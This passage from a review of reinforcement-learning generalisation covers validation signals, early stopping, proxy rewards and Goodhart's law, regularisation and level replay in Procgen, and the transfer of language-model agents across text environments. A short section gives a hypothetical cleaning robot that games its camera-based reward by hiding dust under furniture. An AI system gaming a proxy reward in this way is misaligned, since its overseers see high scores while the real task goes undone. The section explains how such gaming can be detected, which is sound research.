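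3. Add the new transition to the store and update every agent.
4. After every ten episodes, record an extra episode for validation only.

The agents have to share their data because TD error depends on the size of the rewards. An agent that never finds a reward and predicts zero everywhere has a TD error of zero on its own experience. If each agent had its own validation set, the least successful one could have the lowest error.

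The researchers tested AVTD with five forms of regularisation on 13 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run. Over the first 300,000 steps, its average rank among seven methods was 3.15, compared with 3.60 for the best single form of regularisation. On the fish task, choosing by TD error on the training data instead of on the validation set favoured the agent with no regularisation, which did worse. AVTD failed on one task, swinging up a two-link arm, where it settled on a poor choice. It also requires training five agents and uses about a tenth more experience for validation.

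None of these experiments tested agents in new environments. The held-out transitions came from the same environment as the training transitions, so the error on them measures overfitting to the collected data and cannot show whether an agent has memorised its levels. Accurate value predictions may even accompany worse generalisation, as they did in most of the Procgen games that Raileanu and Fergus studied.

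One could instead compute the TD error on transitions from held-out levels. But collecting those transitions requires playing the levels, and if the agent plays them, its return is available anyway. Using recordings of another player would remove the need for the agent to play, but a low error on them would show only that the network's predictions are consistent with the rewards and with each other, not that the agent acts well.

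### When there is only a dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try anything out. This creates a particular danger. If the network overrates an action that nobody took in the recordings, no new experience will correct it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deals with this by adding a penalty to the usual TD error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\delta^2\big]$$

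Here D is the dataset, δ is the TD error, α sets the strength of the penalty, and μ picks actions to which the network currently assigns high values. Minimising the first part lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of the recorded ones.

*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stopping rule for CQL that needs no trials. The developer tracks the average predicted value of the recorded actions, which should rise as the agent learns. If this average later falls, the agent is overfitting, and the developer should keep the checkpoint from the peak. When the policy network learns more slowly than the value network, the next checkpoint may be better.

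The fall comes from CQL's penalty, which pushes the values of unrecorded actions extremely low when there is too much training on too little data. Each prediction depends on the value of the policy's next action, so the low values gradually spread to the recorded actions too. By then the recorded actions look best in almost every state, and the policy drifts back towards copying the dataset's behaviour, which may be poor.

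In simulated robot tasks, Kumar and colleagues varied the dataset size from 50 to 10,000 recorded attempts. The rise and fall appeared with the smaller datasets, and the rule chose checkpoints whose return was close to the best of the run. They then trained a real robot arm to pick up and place an object, using 200 recorded attempts, 35% of which had succeeded. The rule chose the checkpoint from epoch 50, where an epoch is a fixed stretch of training.

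| Checkpoint | Successes in 9 trials |
|---|---|
| Epoch 50 (chosen) | 7 |
| Epoch 75 | 4 |
| Epoch 100 | 4 |
| Epoch 200 | 2 |

With only nine trials each, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be luck, though the drop to 2 is less likely to be. When the researchers added a regulariser, the predicted values levelled off instead of falling. The checkpoints from epochs 75, 100 and 200 then each succeeded seven or eight times, so the choice among them mattered much less.

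A policy can perform badly because it underfits, meaning that the network has not learned the data well enough, rather than because it trained for too long. On another robot, CQL failed all 12 trials of each of two tasks, but its predicted values never fell and its TD error stayed large. Kumar and colleagues took this as a sign of underfitting. With a larger policy network, CQL succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on one task and 8 of 12 on the other.

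The rule depends on how CQL's penalty behaves, although Kumar and colleagues also adapted the rule to one other offline method. With ordinary Q-learning, the values might rise only because the network is overestimating how good its actions are. The values also describe situations in the dataset, so a peak is weak evidence of how well a robot will work somewhere quite different.

### Loss or task success?

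Language-model agents often learn by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded actions. The loss on held-out recordings can then serve as a validation signal. This loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the recorded actions, and computing it requires no interaction with an environment. However, it can be a poor guide to when training should stop.

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on recordings of successful attempts at tasks in two text-based worlds. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, and in ScienceWorld it carries out elementary-school science tasks. The agents trained only on easier types of task, for up to 50 passes through the data. Every five passes, the researchers tested them on new tasks of the same types and on tasks of harder types.

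Validation loss in ALFWorld typically reached its minimum within the first few passes and then rose steadily. Success often kept improving long after that, on both familiar and unfamiliar types of task, and the pattern in ScienceWorld was similar. In several settings, the best results on unfamiliar types came near the end of the 50 passes. Stopping at the lowest loss would have given up these gains, but training for longer is also risky because success dropped sharply at some late checkpoints.

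A lower loss does not always mean more success, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the average loss. The invented figures below describe an agent that always takes its most probable action and must make ten correct decisions in a row. For simplicity, the recorded action is the only correct one.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions it gets right | 90% | 95% |
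| Probability of the recorded action when right | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the recorded action when wrong | 0.3 | 0.000001 |
| Average loss | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Chance of completing the task | 35% | 60% |

The late checkpoint completes far more tasks, but its loss is higher because it makes its rare mistakes with extremely high confidence. In a real household task, several actions may work, so departing from the recording raises the loss but may not cause failure.

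#### Choosing and stopping are different jobs

Task success is not always a better signal than loss for when to stop training. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and a larger one on two image collections, using three different training losses. They chose checkpoints by either a validation loss or the metric used in the final test, such as accuracy.

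They made each choice in two ways, once from the full run and once with early stopping at a patience of 20 passes. To measure the cost of a choice, they calculated

$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{chosen}}}{m_{\text{best}}}$$

where m_chosen is the chosen checkpoint's test score and m_best is the highest test score of any checkpoint in the full run. The table gives the 95th percentile of the shortfall, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. These networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and the loss columns use the same loss for validation. Macro-F1 is a score that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

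| Data and metric | Full run, chosen by loss | Full run, chosen by metric | Early stopping by loss | Early stopping by metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 2.1% |

With the full run available, the task metric chose better checkpoints than the loss in all four rows, but on the tabular data it was worse at deciding when to stop. This is probably because accuracy changes in jumps. It can stay the same for 20 passes while the loss is still falling, which makes the stopping rule end training too soon.

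No signal was best in every combination of data, training loss and metric. On images, for example, one of the alternative losses often did as well as the task metric or slightly better. Every signal's measured shortfall from the best test score in hindsight is somewhat too large, because that best score is partly luck.

Apicella and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but an agent's success rate on a few dozen held-out tasks moves in jumps too. This suggests choosing the checkpoint by held-out success and ending the run with either a long patience or a fixed training budget.

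### When the reward is itself a proxy

A reward function often only approximates what the designer wants. As training increases this proxy reward, the true reward may rise for a while and then fall. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true return in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14×14 squares. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies. For each proxy, they computed a series of policies optimised more and more strongly for it. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how different the proxies were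 from the true reward, so it is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail.

#### A stopping rule based on angles

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Let η(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's return is then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Each policy corresponds to a point η, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and return increases as the policy moves in that direction. If training follows the steepest path, the policy first moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then turns to move along the face. Further turns take it further from the proxy's direction, and it may end up moving at more than 90° to the true reward's direction, so the true return falls while the proxy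 return still rises.

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true return is therefore certain to rise as long as

$$\varphi + \theta < 90^\circ$$

and training stops when this no longer holds. The table shows an invented example with θ = 30°, where both rewards are scaled to length 1.

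| Angle φ to the proxy | Proxy gain per unit of movement | Smallest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 |

The rule stops training before the last stage, although the proxy would have kept rising. The developer doesn't need to measure the true reward during training, but must know θ, which can't be inferred from the proxy scores. The rule can also stop too early, because it stops as soon as some reward function within θ of the proxy could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Calculating η is practical for a small grid, but not for an agent that sees images or writes text.

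#### A stylised example and two real runs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, train language-model agents on one selected decision in a longer task. The proxy in this case estimates the benefit of changing that decision while the agent's other behaviour stays the same. In practice, training can change the other behaviour too. Their stylised example represents this side effect as a penalty that grows steadily with training:

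$$\hat J(x) = 1 - e^{-x}, \qquad J(x) = \hat J(x) - 0.15x$$

Training increases x. The true reward J peaks at x ≈ 1.9, where the proxy Ĵ is rising at a rate of exactly 0.15.

| | Step 10 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.847 | 0.969 |
| True reward | 0.565 | 0.449 |

Chen and colleagues also simulated early stopping with noisy measurements and a patience of 4. Stopping on the true reward ended training at step 9.2 on average, with a true reward of 0.560. Stopping on the proxy ended it at step 19.0, with a true reward of 0.547. The proxy worked almost as well because its curve flattens, and its gains soon become too small to distinguish from the noise. If it had risen in a straight line, it would not have signalled a stop. The penalty builds the fall in true reward into the example, so the example illustrates what can happen without showing that it is common.

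The problem was milder in their real runs. They trained one model, Nemotron-Super-120B, to respond properly when a tool it needs is missing. Its score on validation examples from the training domain rose from 0.602 to a peak of 0.718 at step 35. Its score on a separate benchmark of missing-tool tasks peaked earlier, at 0.545 at step 15. They ran the benchmark only once per checkpoint, so the exact peak is uncertain, but every later checkpoint they tested scored lower.

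In another run, with Gemma, validation accuracy rose from about 0.40 to 0.80, but the overall benchmark score stayed at around 60% between steps 25 and 45. Between steps 30 and 45, scores fell on two kinds of task that the training did not target, from 0.72 to 0.68 on one and from 0.61 to 0.53 on the other. The validation examples measured only the trained skill, so they could not show these losses.

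#### Why held-out environments may not help

Testing an agent on held-out environments does not reveal a faulty reward if the same reward is used to score the agent there. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward when its camera sees no dust, and it learns to push the dust under the furniture. The trick also works in new rooms, so the robot's return is high in both the training and held-out rooms, the generalisation gap is close to zero, and the validation curve gives no reason to stop training.

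To detect this, someone has to score at least some held-out episodes in another way, for example by looking under the furniture. Researchers who rewarded a language model for agreeing with its own most common answer could detect the model's decline because they had the correct answers. Such checks can take a lot of work, but detecting a large decline does not require many of them.

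## What prevents overfitting, and how does it compare with stopping early?

Early stopping can only return an agent that the training run has already produced. If π_t is the agent after t steps and π̂ is the one the stopping rule keeps, then

$$J_{\text{gen}}(\hat\pi) \le \max_t J_{\text{gen}}(\pi_t)$$

At best, early stopping finds the highest point of the held-out return curve. Methods that prevent overfitting change the training, so they can raise the curve. For example, if an agent's held-out return peaks at 6.0 and then falls, perfect stopping gives 6.0. A change to training that makes the curve level off at 7.0 gives a better agent, even without early stopping.

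Prevention can also fail, for instance if a penalty is so strong that the agent learns little. One can combine prevention with early stopping by selecting a checkpoint from a regularised run. The most direct way to prevent overfitting is to add training levels. The methods below matter most when that is not possible.

### Regularisation in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tested six techniques on agents with 500 CoinRun levels, using the IMPALA network. Without them, this network solved about 99% of the training levels and 80% of new ones. Four of the techniques came from supervised learning:

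- L2 regularisation adds a penalty of w times the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss, which keeps the parameters small. The best value of w was 10⁻⁴.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, so the network cannot depend heavily on any one of them. The best probability of switching off a unit was 0.1.
- Image augmentation covered parts of the screen with rectangles of random sizes and colours.
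- Batch normalisation rescaled the signals after every convolutional layer.

The other two made the agent's behaviour more random. In one, the environment swapped the agent's action for a random one with probability ε. The other increased the entropy bonus, which the ordinary agents already had at a low setting.

All six techniques reduced overfitting, though dropout reduced it less than the L2 penalty did. Random actions and a larger entropy bonus helped about equally, and each improved generalisation more than any of the four techniques from supervised learning.

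The methods in that ranking were trained for different numbers of steps. Agents with dropout or extra randomness learned more slowly, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for 512 million steps, compared with 256 million for the L2 penalty. They also compared settings by their scores on the test levels, so the scores at the best settings are probably slightly too high.

Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than using one of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest the three may address similar causes of overfitting. They had little success combining either kind of randomness with the other techniques, and could not explain why.

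### Why randomness helped less in the mazes

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding randomness during training, with much weaker results. In Basic mazes, random starting squares, sticky actions, and the two combined all raised test return a little. Agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly.

Cobbe and colleagues tested whether randomness improves play on new levels of an ordinary game, whereas much of the maze experiment tested whether randomness stops an agent from memorising arbitrary rewards. An agent can memorise such rewards wherever it starts in the maze.

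An accidental move also does less harm in a Basic maze than in CoinRun. In the maze, it usually wastes a step or two, so a memorised route still works. In CoinRun, touching an obstacle ends the episode, so an agent that relies on a precisely timed jump will often die if some of its actions are random. This should favour more cautious play that also works on new levels. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the kinds of randomness between the two games. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary a lot between environments and to be smaller where the game is already random.

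### Matching the method to what changes

A method can work very well for one kind of new environment and badly for another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained agents on a single CoinRun level and then changed only the background. Their method passes the screen through a convolutional layer whose random weights change at every training iteration, which alters colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes and positions. A feature-matching loss also penalises the network if its internal features differ between the original and altered screens. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the coin.

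| Training method | Familiar background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100.0 | 34.6 |
| Dropout | 100.0 | 25.3 |
| L2 penalty | 98.3 | 34.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 93.3 | 31.5 |
| Coloured rectangles | 100.0 | 41.9 |
| Random changes of brightness and colour | 100.0 | 43.1 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random layer and feature matching | 100.0 | 78.1 |

Dropout, the L2 penalty and batch normalisation did not help here, although all three had helped with 500 levels. With one training level and one background, the agent cannot learn from the data alone that the background is irrelevant. The random layer supplies that information, which keeping the parameters small does not do.

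But the random layer did worse than plain PPO in a later comparison across all sixteen Procgen games. Raileanu and Fergus trained the agents on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps. The table gives average scores over ten runs, with PPO's score set to 100.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random layer and feature matching | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 106.7 | 128.3 |
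| Automatically chosen image augmentation | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| Phasic policy gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| Separate networks (DAAC) | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| Separate networks and hidden timing (IDAAC) | 132.2 | 163.7 |

New Procgen levels have new layouts as well as new backgrounds, so ignoring the background solves only part of the problem. In some games, the agent needs the colours that the random layer scrambles, which may be why its training score fell too.

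The five successful methods raised scores on both training and new levels. Some of their benefit therefore comes from learning the games better, and not only from overfitting less. Phasic policy gradient had the highest training score but came third on new levels, so a method that learns the games better does not always overfit less.

### Separate networks for actions and values

The best two methods in the table address the leak from value predictions, which can fill a shared network with features that identify the level. Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC) repeats these steps:

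1. The agent plays training levels with its current policy.
2. A value network learns to predict the discounted reward that followed each state.
3. The algorithm uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action the agent took.
4. A separate policy network adjusts its action probabilities as in PPO, and also learns to predict the advantages.

The second task in step 4 gives the policy network a richer training signal. Raileanu and Fergus point out that policy gradients are noisy and earlier agents with fully separate networks learned very poorly. But in Garcin and colleagues' experiments, predicting advantages made no noticeable difference.

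IDAAC, the invariant version, also tries to remove information about how much of the level remains. A second network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two moments of the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first moment came earlier. The policy network trains to minimise

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when D = 0.5, meaning the discriminator gives both orders equal probability. It rises to 1.20 when the discriminator gives one order a probability of 90%. The policy network therefore learns features that do not reveal the order of events.

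Across Procgen, the discriminator added only 1.4 points to DAAC's score on new levels, while scores varied between runs by about 6 points. Nearly all the improvement over PPO came from DAAC. Hiding the order of events could also hurt an agent that needs to know how much time is left in its task.

### Choosing which levels to replay

Agents usually pick their next training level at random, with equal probability. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, instead choose levels from which the agent probably still has something to learn. Their method needs no control over the generator beyond the ability to load a level by its seed. Each episode works as follows:

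1. Decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. The probability of a replay equals the share of training levels the agent has already seen.
2. For a replay, draw a level from the distribution below.
3. Play the level and use the episode to train the agent as usual.
4. Give the level a new score S, based on how wrong the value predictions were during the episode.

With T steps in the episode and TD errors δ, the score is

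$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left|\sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\right|$$

The inner sum estimates how much better or worse things went from step t than the network predicted, and λ determines how quickly the weight of later errors shrinks. The probability of replaying level i is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

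The level with the highest score has rank 1, and a smaller β favours it more strongly. The second term favours levels whose scores are out of date, because c − C_i is the number of episodes since the agent last played level i. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two terms.

In an invented example, three levels have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the agent last played them 1, 4 and 15 episodes ago. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the replay probabilities are 49.6%, 26.5% and 23.9%. Without the second term, the third level's probability would be 18.2%.

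The method tends to produce a curriculum. The error is small on levels the agent has mastered and on levels that are far too hard, where the agent always fails and the network correctly predicts failure. It is largest on levels the agent solves only some of the time, and harder levels join this group as the agent improves. The agent should also rehearse memorised levels less, since the network predicts their rewards well.

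Prioritized Level Replay significantly improved test return in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Combined with automatically chosen image augmentation, it raised test return by more than 76% over a standard agent. Replay alone raised it by about 28% in Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, using the same 200 levels and the same number of steps as plain PPO and changing only the order and frequency of the levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same kind of replay, with a randomly chosen episode length for each new level.

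### Exploring more of each level

An agent that has found a good route may never learn about the rest of a level, even though a new level may require that knowledge. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) show this in a 5×5 grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agent always starts in the same corner and has to reach a goal in an adjacent corner. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

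They compared two ways of exploring. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that it sometimes acts at random. The other agent adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\left[Q(s,a') + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a')}}\right]$$

Here t is the total number of steps, N(s, a′) counts the agent's earlier tries of a′ in s, and c sets the size of the bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably took the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely between runs.

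Both agents stored their predictions in a table, with a separate entry for every square and action, so poor image features cannot explain the difference. The grid was the same in training and testing, so the experiment shows generalisation only to unfamiliar squares of a familiar level. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu argue that such generalisation matters on new levels too, because an agent there makes mistakes and ends up in situations it would have avoided in training.

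For games with images, they developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). Several output layers share one network, and each predicts a range of possible returns for every action, described by N quantiles θ₁ to θ_N. The method separates two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\text{Var}_{\text{heads}}(\theta_j)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \text{Var}_j\big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{heads}}(\theta_j)\big]$$

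Epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the output layers, or heads, and more experience can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of returns that remains even when the heads agree. Suppose two heads each predict two quantiles of the return. If both heads predict 0 and 10, the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 25. If one head predicts 4 for both quantiles and the other predicts 6 for both, the epistemic variance is 1 and the aleatoric variance is 0. EDE encourages the agent to explore only in the second case.

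The distinction is useful when training on many levels. In some games, such as Ninja, levels of different lengths begin alike, so returns from the opening will vary however much the agent explores it. EDE was the first value-based method to match or beat the leading methods of its time on Procgen, where value-based methods had lagged behind policy-gradient ones.

*Explore-Go* (2024) explains the benefits of exploration in a partly different way. It argues that an agent that explores more also sees more varied data, which helps its network learn better features. If so, exploration works partly like image augmentation.

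### Averaging instead of flattening

Changing the network, sometimes by removing parameters, can also help. The IMPALA network ends with small grids, called feature maps, that show where on the screen it has detected various patterns. It normally flattens these grids into one long list and connects every number to the next layer. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) replaces the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each grid to its average.

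In the standard network, the flattened list has 2,048 numbers. Connecting it to 256 units takes 524,544 parameters, about 84% of the network. With pooling, the list has 32 numbers, one per feature map, and the same connection takes 8,448. The researchers became interested in this layer after a programming mistake shrank it to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well.

The largest pooled network tested scored 17% higher on new Procgen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. At the easy setting, the two designs scored similarly on the training levels, so pooling mainly improved generalisation, but at the hard setting it improved training scores too.

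Pooling probably helps because averaging makes the network less sensitive to where something appears on the screen. The gains were largest in games whose view does not follow the player, where the same object can appear in many positions. This benefit resembles the advantage of convolutional networks in Zhang and colleagues' mazes. However, pooling could hurt in a task where exact positions matter.

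### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

For language-model agents, a new environment often has different rules and commands, so a fall in performance there is not strictly a generalisation gap. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

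| Training environment | Score there, before and after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.23 |

Skills carried over well within an environment. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The average gain from one environment to another was only 3.4 points, and gains depended on what the environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction.

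Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. Every BabyAI level allows this shortcut, so held-out BabyAI levels would not reveal it.

Training in several environments gives the agent more skills, but the evidence that it helps in unseen ones is mixed. Agents trained on all five environments, either mixed together or one after another, did well in all five, but that left no unseen environment to test them in. Xi and colleagues also trained agents on two environments and tested them in the other three. Adding a second environment after WebShop raised the TextCraft score by 10 to 16 points, but adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. An agent can therefore still learn a harmful shortcut from a more varied training set.

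#### Irrelevant details and explicit reasoning

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found more forgetting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for 150 steps in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, which simulates a science laboratory. The model had already learned from example episodes in all of them except Sokoban.

They also tested a form of text augmentation, adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in half of the training attempts. The table shows success rates in percent, with the last three columns averaged over the three environments the agent did not train in.

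| Training environment | Gain there, in points | Others before training | Others after training | Others after training with added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 24.8 | 22.5 | Not tested |

Training in any one environment lowered success in all three others. The added details recovered nearly all of the average loss after WebShop training, but only about a sixth after ALFWorld training. They had little effect on the gain in the training environment, except in ALFWorld, where they reduced it by 4 points. Too many details made the tasks hard to learn.

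Explicit reasoning made a larger difference. After ALFWorld training, agents that wrote out their reasoning solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0% for agents that trained and acted without it. After Sokoban training, agents averaged 22.3% success in other environments with reasoning and 14.3% without, although the agents without reasoning had learned Sokoban much better. Part of this difference may have existed before training, because the agents without reasoning also took the tests without it. There were exceptions, such as after WebShop training, when agents without reasoning did better at Sokoban.

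The two studies disagree about whether training in one environment usually helps or harms performance in others. They used different models, and Liu, Guan and colleagues had only recently taught theirs some of the skills. In a version without the example episodes, 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised WebShop success from almost zero to 34.4%, and training on ALFWorld then cut it to 15.2%. Recently learned skills may be easier to overwrite, but neither study tested this.

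### Comparing prevention with stopping

Most of the Procgen results above compare agents at the end of a fixed run, so they do not show how a regularised agent would do against the best checkpoint of an ordinary one. For checkpoint selection alone to match IDAAC, PPO's best checkpoint would have to score about 64% higher on new levels than its last one, on average across the games, which would require a very large decline late in training. Early stopping could more plausibly match the smaller gains from dropout or an L2 penalty in CoinRun.

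A fair test of prevention against early stopping would give both the same total computation and use the same validation levels to choose a checkpoint from each. Total computation matters because prevention can be slow. CoinRun agents with dropout trained for 512 million steps, and in that time one could train two ordinary agents for 256 million steps each and keep the better checkpoint.

The longer runs by Liu, Guan and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. Extending Sokoban training from 150 to 300 steps raised the gain in Sokoban from 35.7 to 68.4 points and lowered average success elsewhere from 22.3% to 21.4%. Stopping at 150 steps would protect about 1 point elsewhere and give up nearly 33 in Sokoban. Adding irrelevant details to the 150-step training raised success elsewhere by 1.3 points without reducing the gain in Sokoban. The differences elsewhere are small enough to be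 partly noise, but the loss in Sokoban from stopping early is not.

Without training, the model would have kept more of its other skills (26.1%) than with either option. When the goal is to keep existing abilities and the new skill is worth little, stopping very early can work better than preventing overfitting.

New training environments can also make further training worthwhile when more training on the old ones no longer helps. *SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) started with a robot-navigation policy that had already trained on 142 scanned homes. In unseen homes, the policy found 48.3% of the objects it had to look for. More training on the same scans lowered this to 47.6%, so stopping would have been better. The same amount of training on 120 generated rooms instead, with tall wardrobes blocking the view, raised it to 49.5%. These differences are small for a test of 864 episodes.

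The layout of the generated rooms mattered as well as their number. In a separate experiment, policies trained from scratch in generated houses found more objects in real homes than policies trained in the same number of scanned homes. Placing the same furniture at random removed most of that advantage. Random placement often split the floor into areas the robot could not move between, so the robot practised searching only part of the house.
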